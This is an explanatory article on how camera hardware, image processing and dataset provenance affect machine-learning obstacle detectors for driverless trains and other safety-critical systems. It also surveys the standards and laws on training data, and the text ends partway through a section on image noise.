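# Dataset provenance and sensor dependence in machine learning perception for safety-critical systems

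## How a scene becomes training data, and what provenance records

A perception model turns sensor data into statements about the world, such as "obstacle on the track". Trains, cars, aircraft and medical scanners increasingly depend on such models. Engineers supply many example images with the right answers, rather than writing rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its answers fit. Each image came from a particular sensor with particular settings, and most were processed and compressed before training. Provenance is the record of who collected the data, where, with which sensor and settings, and what happened to the files afterwards. Where a wrong answer can kill, an assessor has to decide whether data collected and processed in one way can support a product that collects or processes its data differently.

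*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) argues that results from cars do not transfer directly to freight trains, because trains need to detect obstacles at different distances and determine whether an object is on their own track. The paper analyses false negatives, in which the detector reports a clear track although an obstacle is there. A company building an obstacle detector for a driverless freight train might still train it on photographs taken from cars, because road datasets are large and public, while recording on a railway requires a locomotive, a closed line and safety staff. When the Dutch infrastructure manager ProRail, the freight operator Lineas and the manufacturer Alstom automated a shunting locomotive at Oosterhout between 2020 and 2022, they had only that locomotive to gather data with. ProRail's *Automatic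 Shunting* (2023) contrasts this with Tesla's thousands of systems on the road.

*The Autonomous Siemens Tram* (Palmer, Sema and colleagues, 2020) describes a real case close to the imagined one. The team fitted a tram with a commercial object detector developed for cars. The tram gave public demonstration rides in Potsdam in 2018, with a safety driver aboard. The detector found cars and pedestrians almost every time, but it also raised many false alarms, and it sometimes missed objects close to the tram when the cameras sat high on the windscreen.

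### From light to a stored image

When a camera records a person standing on the track, the focal length of its lens fixes the field of view and therefore how many pixels the person gets at a distance. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) describes a rail dataset recorded through a lens covering 85.7 degrees across 1,920 pixels. Assuming an ideal lens, a person half a metre wide spans about seven pixels at 70 m and fewer than two at 300 m, which is roughly the distance at which the Oosterhout system, with radar and several cameras, first detected people. A 10-degree lens on the same sensor would give that person 18 pixels at 300 m. *OSDaR23* (Tagiew, Klasek and colleagues, 2023), which describes another rail dataset, recommends high resolution and narrow fields of view because trains need about five times the braking distance of road vehicles and cannot swerve. Carmakers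 have much less reason to fit such a lens for city driving.

Lenses can also add coloured fringes to edges (chromatic aberration) and darken the corners of the frame (vignetting). *An End-to-End Real-World Camera Imaging Pipeline* (2024) treats vignetting together with dark shading, another unevenness that depends on a pixel's position in the frame.

Brightness depends on three settings. Aperture is the size of the opening in the lens, exposure time is how long the sensor collects light, and gain is the amplification of the signal afterwards, which photographers meet as ISO. *JOCA* (2025), a study of how to design camera hardware and exposure control together, models the intensity of a pixel as

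I = φ × E × G

where φ stands for the light arriving at the pixel, E for exposure time and G for gain. Aperture acts through φ. The model then adds noise and clips every value above the sensor's maximum.

Two cameras can produce the same I with different combinations of exposure time, aperture and amplification, but their images will differ. Photons arrive at random, so a count of n photons has a random error of about √n. A camera that collects 10,000 photons in a pixel has noise of 1%. One that collects 100 and amplifies the signal a hundredfold produces an equally bright pixel with noise of 10%, before thermal noise from the electronics. A longer exposure reduces this noise but blurs moving objects, since a train at 100 km/h travels 46 cm in a sixtieth of a second. A wider aperture also lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus. If a low sun pushes pixels past their maximum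 value, later processing cannot recover the lost detail.

The sensor's output is not yet a picture. Each pixel has typically measured one colour only, and the image signal processor (ISP) has to build the rest. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) gives the conventional steps:

1. Subtract the black level, a fixed bias in the sensor's readings.
2. Demosaic, that is, estimate the missing colours at each pixel.
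3. Remove noise.
4. Correct the colours with a 3×3 matrix.
5. Squeeze the range of brightness into what a display can show (tone mapping).
6. Encode the file.

The order of processing steps in an image signal processor (ISP) also varies. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) removes noise before demosaicing and takes each camera's white balance, black and white levels and colour matrix from the file metadata. Commercial ISPs are proprietary, and engineers tune them module by module. Two vehicles with the same sensor chip can therefore produce different images, and a firmware update can change the images from a single vehicle.

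The finished image is then stored. PNG keeps every pixel value, while JPEG and video codecs usually discard detail to save space. Even JPEG at quality 90, a fairly mild setting, lowered the performance of the method in *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines*.

Before training, software decodes the file and usually resizes it to the dimensions that the network accepts. Decoders can round values differently, and resizing filters smooth differently. Shrinking an image also discards pixels. The largest images in OSDaR23 are 4,112 pixels wide, and reducing one to 512 leaves a person who was 20 pixels wide with about two and a half. Palmer and colleagues used a 512-pixel network to read tram signals and avoided this problem by cropping. Their system used a map to predict where the next signal would appear in the image, and gave the network only that region.

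### How a network learns from it

Annotators now attach the answer, typically a box around the person and the word "person". The network holds a great many weights, numbers that determine how pixel values combine into an output. In the simplest case, a single layer that outputs a probability p of an obstacle, training compares p with the true label y (1 for an obstacle, 0 for none) and changes each weight by

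Δwᵢ = η (y − p) xᵢ

where xᵢ is the input that the weight multiplies and η is a small step size. Deep networks pass corrections of this kind back through many layers. The rule contains nothing about what xᵢ stands for. If xᵢ tends to be high in the images with obstacles and low in the others, its weight goes up, whether xᵢ responds to a pair of legs or to the noise pattern of the camera that happened to record the obstacles.

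A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the object. *Towards Sensor Data Abstraction of Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems* (Reichert, Lang and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that had to work out how patches of an image fitted together. It appears to have used the lens's colour fringes, without needing the picture's content. Privacy measures can also create a shortcut, because a detector trained on a dataset that blurs every face can learn to find blur. For that reason, RailGoerl24's makers agreed with their actors to leave faces unaltered, whereas OSDaR23 has blurred faces.

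Developers divide their data into three sets to avoid overestimating how well a model works. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights and the validation set to choose between versions and decide when to stop training. They should use the test set only at the end, to estimate performance on images that played no part in development. This works only if the sets are independent, which is hard to achieve with video because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026), in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*, split 2,500 rail images by place into 1,500 for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing, and keep the test answers unpublished. The split that OSDaR23 suggests is less strict, with recordings from Hamburg's Altona station in both the training and test sets.

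Independence is still not enough if all three sets differ from the data the product will receive in use. A difference between training data and data in use is called a distribution shift. Safety engineers describe the intended conditions of use as the operational design domain (ODD), which for the freight train might name certain lines, a top speed, and day and night running in rain but not in heavy snow. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, the Bosch engineers Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) distinguish the distribution of situations in the ODD from the distribution of sensor data, meaning the actual pixel values. They count a different camera, or different processing after capture, as a source of shift in its own right. A borrowed dataset could therefore contain every situation in the ODD, in the right proportions, and still have the wrong distribution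 of pixel values.

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). A detector assigns a confidence to each box, and engineers choose the confidence above which the train reacts. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more obstacles but raises more false alarms. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision summarises precision over the whole range of recall as the threshold varies. mAP averages this over object classes, and often over stricter and looser definitions of a correct box. Each definition sets a minimum intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

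In *SynRailObs* (2025), which trains detectors on synthetic rail images, mAP fell from about 0.7 for obstacles within 15 m to between 0.42 and 0.48 at 60 to 75 m. Obstacles 70 m away covered fewer than 20 pixels at the test site, but distant obstacles were also rare in the dataset, so size may not fully explain the drop. mAP includes results at thresholds that will never be used on the train, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that the detector finds 70% of obstacles. The false-negative rate has to come from a separate count of missed obstacles at the threshold used in service.

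### What a provenance record should hold

The provenance record needs an entry for every step in the chain above that can differ between two systems. RailGoerl24 is one of the better-documented rail datasets, and the right-hand column below shows what its paper supplies.

| Part of the record | What it should hold | Entry for RailGoerl24 |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Place, date, light, weather, real or staged events | Test centre near Görlitz, 24 April 2024, no night recordings, amateur actors |
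| Hardware | Camera, lens, firmware, mounting, calibration | Axis P3925-R, 3.6 mm lens, 2.45 m above the track, tilted slightly down |
| Capture | Exposure time, aperture, gain, automatic or fixed control, frame rate | 25 frames per second; no exposure time, aperture or gain |
| Processing | ISP settings, file format and quality, later crops, blurs and re-saves | Faces unaltered; no ISP or compression settings |
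| Labels | Labelling rules, who or what drew the labels, checks | Boxes by an algorithm, then manual correction |
| Selection | Which frames the makers kept, and for which set | Every 15th frame |

The documentation gives the camera's height to the centimetre but omits the settings that govern noise and blur. Similarly, OSDaR23's sensor table lists camera models, resolution, frame rate and the 8-bit PNG format, but not exposure or gain.

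Provenance should record how sensors were mounted. For their first recordings at Oosterhout, ProRail and its partners put the camera at about the height planned for the final installation, so that the data would resemble what the real system would gather. Provenance should also record calibration, partly because labels can depend on it. For *A Multi-Sensor Dataset for Monitoring the Operational Environment of Rail Vehicles*, Diotallevi, Gudiño and colleagues (2026) first drew labels in the three-dimensional point clouds from lidar (a laser scanner) and then projected them onto the camera images, so an error in a camera's recorded position would shift the boxes in its images. The team checked calibration before annotation began, reworked projected labels where necessary, and ran new trial rounds for every new sensor configuration.

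Labelling rules are easy to overlook, but they can limit what a network learns even when its training images come from the right setting. Bätz and colleagues tested how well three networks marked low-growing plants between the rails. After training on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the networks scored between 4 and 6 out of 100 on IoU. Further training on RailSem19, a set of real railway scenes, left them between 0 and 8. RailSem19's annotators had not labelled plants on the track as vegetation. Further training on images with such labels brought the scores to between 33 and 40.

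A typical web photograph comes with far less recorded information than any of these datasets. In *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision*, Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) examined two standard collections of Flickr photographs. They were able to recover camera metadata for 59% of the training images and 58% of the validation images in COCO, and for 31% of the images in VOC 2007. They used ISO as a stand-in for gain, which most consumer cameras do not report. Such metadata rarely includes the camera's height above the ground or a full history of edits and re-saves.

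### Three uses of borrowed data

Whether these gaps matter depends on how the borrower uses the data. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on borrowed images, then continues training it on images from the product's own sensor (fine-tuning). In final training, borrowed images are the last to change the weights. As test evidence, they are used to persuade an assessor that the model is good enough, and they don't change the weights.

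Pretraining is probably the training stage that best tolerates images from other cameras. Bätz and colleagues trained three rail-track detectors on their own images, with and without pretraining on RailSem19. Pretraining raised the combined score of one detector from 37.6 to 41.3 and of another from 37.0 to 40.4, but made almost no difference to the third (45.6 without, 45.4 with). A variety of cameras may even help at this stage. Reichert and colleagues argue that a model trained on COCO can avoid a bias towards any one sensor because the dataset's pictures came from many different consumer cameras.

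Using borrowed data for final training is riskier than using it for pretraining, because no later step corrects what the model learned. On the RAIL-BENCH test images, a detector trained only on COCO scored 54.5 for finding people, and 71.2 after fine-tuning on rail images. A second detector improved from 45.4 to 58.7. The size of these gains is notable because people look much the same from a train. The gains do not isolate the effect of the camera, since scenery, viewing distance and labelling rules also changed. The fine-tuned models also started from COCO weights, so the photographs that made a poor final training set had been used to pretrain them.

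Borrowed data pose a different danger in testing than in training. A model that has learned the wrong thing from borrowed training data will fail a good test, and the developer can repair it. Abrecht and colleagues point out that if the test data come from the wrong camera, the score does not accurately estimate performance in the field, and the error stays hidden unless someone examines the model under the target conditions. They do consider images from other sensors and mounting positions useful for testing robustness. But good performance on images from a car's camera does not establish how often a detector will miss a person in images from the train's camera.

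Data from the right hardware can also be weak test evidence. The Oosterhout team saw no false negatives for people, cars and wagons within the system's field of view, but they had trained the system on the same obstacles they used in the tests. ProRail draws no statistical conclusion from the result.

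## Why safety engineers object to borrowed data and sensors

Safety engineers normally check software against a specification, a written statement of what the software must do for every kind of input. Nobody has written a complete one for recognising a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute. It contains only some of the possible inputs, and nothing guarantees that these examples represent the rest. Successful training does not count as verification either, because training fits the model to those same examples.

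Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much this limits an assessor. They weighted the software checking methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, by how strongly the standard recommends each one. Without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods still apply, even if engineers can read the model's inner workings. With a specification but an unreadable model, 97% of the testing methods apply but only 26% of the verification methods. A neural network that detects pedestrians lacks a specification and is also unreadable. The percentages cover only which methods apply, so they don't measure how many dangerous faults would go undetected.

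*Sufficiency of training data*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, describes a dataset as an encoding of the requirements that developers want the model to meet. On that view, a developer who borrows a dataset also adopts requirements that someone else chose. Images recorded from cars, for example, encode what obstacles look like on a road, at the distances that matter to a driver, through a car's camera.

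An assessor has to approve one system for one operational design domain (ODD). This approval usually relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated context. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress that nobody can claim safety for a model on its own, because the claim depends on the system around the model, the environment and its hazards.

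Test statistics have the same limitation. If a detector finds all of 3,000 obstacles, each in an independent test image, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 0.1% of obstacles, provided that future images come from the same source as the test images. The calculation does not account for a change of source, such as a different camera.

Evidence from another source or sensor therefore needs a further argument that the differences do not matter. A complete ban on reuse would rule out all test evidence, because test conditions always differ from the conditions of use, even if only in the year's weather or the individual unit of the same camera. Engineers routinely accept such small differences. The dispute is over how much justification a larger difference needs, and who has to supply it.

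### Why results from cars do not carry over to trains

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined how a freight train that runs on open lines with no staff aboard could be approved. They set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour on false negatives from the obstacle detection system, or one in ten million operating hours, and concluded that such a train could meet it at up to 120 km/h with several independent detection channels. They judged that railways cannot easily reuse carmakers' camera test results as evidence for approval, because trains have to detect obstacles and landmarks at greater distances and their cameras have to work under stronger vibration.

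A freight train that brakes at 0.5 m/s², an assumed but plausible rate, needs about 1.1 km to stop from 120 km/h. By contrast, Paterson and colleagues give an example of a road vehicle that must detect stop signs within 80 m. Even if a camera passed every test at 80 m, the results would not be evidence of what it shows at a kilometre.

The longer distance requires a narrower lens, which also magnifies vibration. On a sensor 1,920 pixels wide, a shake of one hundredth of a degree during the exposure smears the image by about a fifth of a pixel with the wide lens used for RailGoerl24. With a 10-degree lens, the same shake smears the image by nearly two pixels, and a person 1.1 km away is only about five pixels wide.

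The other difference that Gleirscher and colleagues raised is that a train's perception system must tell whether an obstacle is on the train's own track. This also limits reuse, because a box around a pedestrian in a street image contains no information about tracks. A system can therefore score well on street images without being tested on this function.

Peleska and colleagues do allow evidence from another product to be reused where conditions match. High-speed trains already carry radar and satellite positioning antennas, and they accept that an autonomous train can reuse the certification credit already obtained for those sensors. The radar evidence comes from a different train, but that train also runs on rails, with comparable mounting and vibration.

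This objection is an engineering judgement of a few sentences, with no accompanying experiment. It describes what could go wrong when a car's camera results are applied to a train, but gives no basis for estimating how many more obstacles the train would miss. It also concerns only camera test results, so images from cars might still be useful as training data.

### What standards ask for

In 2023, Peleska and colleagues found no guidance on machine learning in EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129, the standards that European railway systems must follow to gain type certification, so they used UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, in their analysis. UL describes it as a list of topics that a safety case must address, including machine learning and how the product senses its environment. As Peleska and colleagues apply it, the developer must evaluate each stage from sensor to brakes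 under all conditions in the ODD and deal with the risk that a sensor degrades. The standard does not prescribe a technology, so a developer who borrows data has to defend that choice in the safety case. According to the scope note that GlobalSpec reproduces, meeting the requirements may not be enough for an acceptable safety case.

Peleska and colleagues also write, citing a YouTube video, that the US Department of Transportation approved UL 4600 for autonomous road vehicles, but the evidence does not support this. Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) that the department had representatives on the committee that voted for it. That may be the source of the claim, but a committee vote is not a regulator's approval. The standard's publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, describes compliance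 as voluntary in *Autonomous Vehicles*. Koopman adds that the standard requires an independent assessor, though the assessor may work for the developer's company.

The department's road safety agency, NHTSA, has not adopted the standard since. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), months after the first edition of UL 4600, NHTSA only asked for comments on what a safety framework should contain. It proposed a voluntary scheme in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) but withdrew it on 26 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A month later NHTSA announced a three-year consortium to gather data for the first American performance standards for autonomous vehicles, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*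 (2026).

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without anything breaking, as when a working camera and a working network together miss a person. Abrecht and colleagues explain that clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and that clause 13 requires monitoring in the field. Both clauses matter for borrowed data because a developer who has never tested with the product's own camera has more unknowns to account for. But Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, lists the lack of explicit support for dataset management as one of the standard's gaps.

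ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, addresses datasets more directly. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) turn its guidelines into a working procedure that starts from a safety goal, derives measurable requirements for the dataset, and links each one to evidence that the dataset meets it. They also note that the choice and placement of sensors determine a system's range and blind spots.

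Even so, dataset requirements can omit the details of image capture. Abbaspour and colleagues observe that large car datasets usually come with requirements for annotation, such as the minimum number of distinct traffic lights, and for the environment, such as country, weather and time of day. Neither kind covers exposure time, gain or image processing. The same paper describes compressing camera and lidar data as a way to cut storage costs. A dataset could meet both kinds of requirement and still consist of images that differ from those the vehicle will process.

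Rabe's proposal for fitting existing datasets to an ODD has a similar gap. It describes the ODD as a set of scenarios, each covering the vehicle's motion, the motion of others and the environment, which can include a minimum light level. Developers match each image to a scenario, discard images that match none, and collect more for scenarios with too few. This would remove motorway scenes from a dataset for city driving, but it would keep city scenes recorded with an unsuitable camera unless the description also specified the camera.

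The guidance that deals most explicitly with reuse comes from the University of York. Paterson and colleagues set out a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which builds a safety case for a learned component in six stages. The data stage asks for four properties:

- Relevance: the data represent the operating environment and the system that will use the model.
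- Completeness: the data cover the conditions that could affect performance, such as rain, fog and glare.
- Accuracy: errors and variations in collection, processing and labelling stay within stated limits.
- Balance: each class has enough examples.

AMLAS accepts that developers often reuse datasets, but requires them to argue that the data are suitable. In its example of a detector for British stop signs, the training images must sufficiently represent those from the vehicle's own camera. The hypothetical developer used a different camera, and argues that its performance characteristics are comparable and its resolution identical. The images also come from Germany, so the developer has to remove signs that do not exist on British roads.

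The two answers are not equally good. Anyone can check whether a German sign remains in the dataset, but "comparable" performance is much vaguer, and two cameras with the same resolution can differ in noise, blur, colour processing and compression. The example is meant to show the form of the argument, and a real assessor should ask for measurements. AMLAS provides for some later, when the developer tests the finished model on separate verification data and must argue that the test platform sufficiently represents the operational one.

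Practitioners find such requirements hard to write. In *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people at five companies that work on driving automation. The difficulties they reported included specifying data and annotations. The paper also notes that it is hard to connect data quality directly to the quality of the finished function. Without that connection, a developer can't easily say how similar two cameras have to be.

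### What the law requires

As adopted in 2024, Article 10 of the EU's binding AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training, validation and test data, including where the data came from and how they are labelled and cleaned. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must also reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. The article does not mention cameras or codecs, but a dataset recorded with a camera unlike the product's own could be unrepresentative.

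Article 10 will not apply directly to most of the vehicles in this debate. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) explains that products in Section A of the Act's first annex, including medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements as well as existing product law. Section B covers trains, cars and aircraft, and any AI requirements for these products come through product law alone. A train manufacturer therefore has to look to railway law for any binding rule on training data.

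The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, also delayed key deadlines in the Act, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports. Medical devices that need third-party assessment must now comply with the high-risk rules by 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). The amendment limits some of the Act's requirements where medical device law already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements, so makers of medical scanners do not yet know exactly how much of Article 10 will apply to them.

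Medical device regulators in America, Canada and Britain came closer to addressing sensors in their non-binding 2021 principles of good machine learning practice. They asked developers to represent measurement inputs, as well as patients, in training and test data. For a scanner, these inputs would naturally include the machine and its settings.

Aviation and space have guidance too. Rabe reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published 72 objectives for approving systems with machine learning, because DO-178C, the established standard for aircraft software, does not suit such systems. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), written for European space projects, likewise concludes that the existing rules for space software do not suit machine learning. It offers guidelines for selecting and validating data, but excludes software in the most critical category.

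| Document | Force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Latest edition that GlobalSpec lists is from March 2023 |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | First issued in 2019, revised in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Issued in 2024 |
| AMLAS | Voluntary method | Journal article from 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Binding EU law | High-risk rules reach medical devices on 2 August 2028; trains, cars and aircraft come under their own product laws |
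| EASA's 72 objectives | Guidance | Published; no complete solution across industries, in Rabe's view |
| ECSS handbook | Guidance | First issue, November 2024 |

A voluntary standard can become binding on a developer, for instance if a customer writes it into a contract. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600, describes a US bill that would require a safety case for autonomous commercial trucks. The bill would not make UL 4600 compulsory, but the publisher presents the standard as a way to comply.

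### What a developer must test again after a change

A developer's own old data can also count as borrowed. If a railway replaces the cameras on its trains, every image it has collected so far comes from different hardware. Paterson and colleagues explain that the arguments in a safety case hold only in the context the developer has stated, which includes the description of the system. The developer therefore has to find each claim that relies on evidence from the old camera, and either renew the evidence or explain why it still applies. Abrecht and colleagues exclude major changes, such as a new type of sensor, from their analysis.

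The table applies this reasoning to four common changes. The tests follow from how each component affects the image, and no standard prescribes them in this form.

| Change | Evidence in doubt | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, lens or mounting | Miss rate at each distance, calibration, position of obstacles | Field tests across the ODD, calibration, assignment of obstacles to the correct track |
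| Exposure, gain or aperture | Performance in low light, in glare and at speed | New recordings at the extremes of light and speed |
| Image processing firmware | Results that depend on colour, contrast or noise | Old and new firmware on the same raw recordings, then a smaller field test |
| Codec or quality setting | Detection of small and distant objects | Test images stored with the old and new settings; also delay and lost frames if the codec sits between camera and model |

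Engineers can test changes to processing more easily than changes to capture. If the developer has kept raw sensor readings, engineers can run them through the new firmware or codec and compare the model's outputs image by image. They cannot do this reliably for a longer exposure, because the old recording lacks the extra light and motion blur that a longer exposure would have captured.

Many developers use a codec to compress recordings for storage, while the model on the vehicle receives uncompressed images straight from the camera. If a developer compresses the archive more heavily, the vehicle doesn't change, but the training images differ more from those the model receives in use. The developer then has to test the next model trained from that archive on uncompressed images.

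Retraining a model after a camera change requires more testing than keeping the old one. If the developer keeps the old model, comparing its results on images from the old and new cameras can show which results have changed. Retraining on images from the new camera also changes the model's weights, and performance may drop in conditions that the camera change did not affect, so the developer has to repeat the whole set of safety tests. Monitoring in service, which clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires, can catch some of the problems these tests miss, but only after the changed system has entered traffic.

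### The case for reuse

Some developers might never collect enough data if each had to collect all of it with its own final hardware. In *Requirements and specifications for Data Factory*, Neumaier, Dubiel and colleagues (2024) expect individual rail companies to struggle to gather enough sensor data for fully automated trains. They work mainly for the German rail company Deutsche Bahn and wrote the document for a European research programme. Peleska and colleagues' project, led by Airbus, was meant to study aircraft that taxi, take off and land by themselves, but they studied trains instead because the available specifications and datasets were insufficient.

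Neumaier and colleagues propose a shared Data Factory. Loggers on trains record sensor data, trackside stations transfer it, and a data centre stores, labels and simulates scenes and uses them to train models. Deutsche Bahn has built a prototype with five petabytes of storage. A network of such factories would let rail companies across Europe exchange recordings.

Pooling on this scale makes provenance more important. The Data Factory's definition of hardware configuration includes the lens configuration and the serial numbers of sensors and accessories such as lenses. A borrower could use these records to choose recordings from cameras like its own. The trackside stations also select data, so that only high-quality, important recordings need to be sent to the data centre. This saves bandwidth but changes the mix of scenes. If the selection favours dramatic events, the miss rate measured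 on the pooled data will not match that on an ordinary journey.

The best reason to pool data is to collect more examples of rare events. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a rare event with severe consequences can affect safety as much as a frequent one, and that a detector may perform poorly on objects it has seldom seen. Suppose a fallen tree blocks one operator's line twice a year while a recording train is nearby. Ten similar operators would collect 20 recordings in a year, while one operator would need a decade. Staged and simulated events can help, but they differ from real ones in their own ways.

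Developers also reuse trained models because training from scratch is expensive. In the AMLAS example, the developer starts with a network used in an autonomous truck, reasoning that trucks and cars meet similar driving scenes, and then continues training it for the new vehicle.

### How far each argument extends

The case for reuse is stronger in pretraining. The developer still trains the model on images from the product's own sensor and can test it on them too, so the assessor does not have to trust the borrowed images. The rail-track results, in which pretraining helped two detectors and left a third almost unchanged, fit this view. The model could still depend on characteristics of the borrowed camera after later training, but tests with the product's sensor have a fair chance of exposing this.

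In final training, a developer with no recordings of fallen trees will probably do better with another railway's recordings than with none. Abrecht and colleagues regard images from several sensors as a natural way to add variety if developers use them carefully. But if all the images of fallen trees come from a borrowed camera and all the images of clear track come from the railway's own, the camera predicts the label perfectly. The model can then learn to recognise the borrowed camera and miss a tree in front of the railway's own. Adding images of clear track from the borrowed camera, and of staged obstacles from the railway's own, makes the camera a weaker predictor of the label.

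For test evidence, the safety engineers have a much stronger argument. Test results from one camera don't apply to a different one just because a developer is short of data. Borrowed tests can still find faults, though. If a detector misses a fallen tree in another railway's recording, engineers have a weakness to investigate. AMLAS calls for verification data to over-represent difficult cases, and pooled recordings of rare events are a good source of them.

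A developer could make borrowed test results more useful by recording a sample of scenes with the camera used for the borrowed data and the system's own camera side by side. If the model gives the same answers on both recordings across the relevant distances, light and weather, the assessor has measured evidence for giving the larger borrowed set some weight. The sample would need to include small and distant obstacles, since an average over easy scenes could hide the most serious misses. Recording it would cost far less than collecting the whole test set again.

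## What theory says about moving a model to another sensor

Developers can use side-by-side recordings to measure how a change of camera affects one model. Theory can explain why such a change matters and identify which changes a developer can correct, but it rarely predicts how much performance the model will lose.

A model's expected error is an average over the images it will receive. For a given camera,

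error = Σ P(s) × e(s)

where the sum runs over all scenes s, P(s) is how often each scene occurs, and e(s) is the chance that the model answers wrongly when that camera photographs the scene. P(s) describes the world, while e(s) also depends on the camera. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people by day and 5% at night, and one person in ten appears at night. It misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4% of people overall. A camera with a smaller aperture might raise the night figure to 20%, and the overall figure to 2.9%, although the same people stand in the same places and nobody has touched the model.

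*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a rule that gives each input its correct label. A new camera on the same railway line therefore creates a new domain. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) also lists medical imaging protocols as a cause of such changes of domain.

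### Focal length and apparent distance

An object's height in an image follows from similar triangles:

h = f × H / Z

An object's height in an image is h = fH/Z, where h is that height in pixels, f the focal length in pixels, H the object's real height and Z its distance. A 1.7 m person 50 m away is 34 pixels tall with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and 68 pixels tall with 2,000. If a model learned to judge distance from size on the 1,000-pixel camera, where a 68-pixel person is 25 m away, it would estimate 25 m for the person 50 m from the 2,000-pixel camera.

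That mistake would make a train brake too early. A model that moved from the longer lens to the shorter one would make the opposite mistake and report 100 m, which is more dangerous. The focal lengths of rail lenses can differ by much more than a factor of two. The wide lens used for RailGoerl24 has a focal length of about 1,035 pixels, compared with about 10,970 for a 10-degree lens on the same sensor. If a model that estimated distance from apparent size moved from the wide lens to the 10-degree lens, it would report a person 300 m away as 28 m away.

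Even a better network cannot determine an object's distance from its size in the image alone. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Metric3D* that if one camera has twice the focal length of another and stands twice as far from an object, the object is the same size in both images. A network trained on both images therefore sees the same appearance labelled with two different distances.

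Some current models make almost exactly this error. Noor and Arifin (2026), in *Zoom In, Scale Out*, cropped photographs and enlarged the crops to the original size. This has the same geometric effect as using a longer lens from the same spot, so the correct distances did not change. In tests on 800 images, a threefold zoom reduced the distance estimates of Depth Anything V2, a widely used model that works from a single photograph, to about 0.35 of their original values. A model that relied only on apparent size would have reduced them to 0.33. Models that also estimate the focal length did better, but they underestimated how much it had changed.

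*How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) found that another network, MonoDepth, ignored the size of known obstacles and relied on their vertical position in the image. This cue also depends on the camera. On flat ground, an obstacle touches the ground f × c / Z pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels, c is the camera's height and Z is the distance to the obstacle. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 m up, that is 30 pixels for an obstacle at 50 m. Raising the camera to 3 m doubles it to 60 pixels, which a model trained with the lower camera would estimate as 25 m. Tilting the original camera down by one degree shifts the image up by about 17 pixels, so the same obstacle appears to be about 120 m away unless the model corrects for the tilt, which MonoDepth did only partially.

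Developers can correct for focal length if they know it. Yin and colleagues convert every training distance to the value it would have for one reference camera, then convert the trained model's estimates back for the actual camera. If the reference focal length is 1,000 pixels and the actual one is 2,000, the 68-pixel person has a reference distance of 25 m, which the software doubles to recover 50 m. This let them train one model on over 8 million images from more than 10,000 cameras.

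The correction depends on the provenance record. When Noor and Arifin gave a later version of Metric3D a cropped image with the focal length of the uncropped original, the model made nearly the same error as one with no camera information. Some images contain no clue that could replace the record. For example, a flat wall facing the camera looks the same from nearby through a short lens as from further away through a long one.

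### Light and noise

A wrong focal length makes a model misread information that the image still contains, whereas a shortage of light removes information. If photons release N electrons in a pixel, the random variation is again about √N. The electronics add read noise, with a standard deviation of r electrons. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

SNR = N / √(N + r²)

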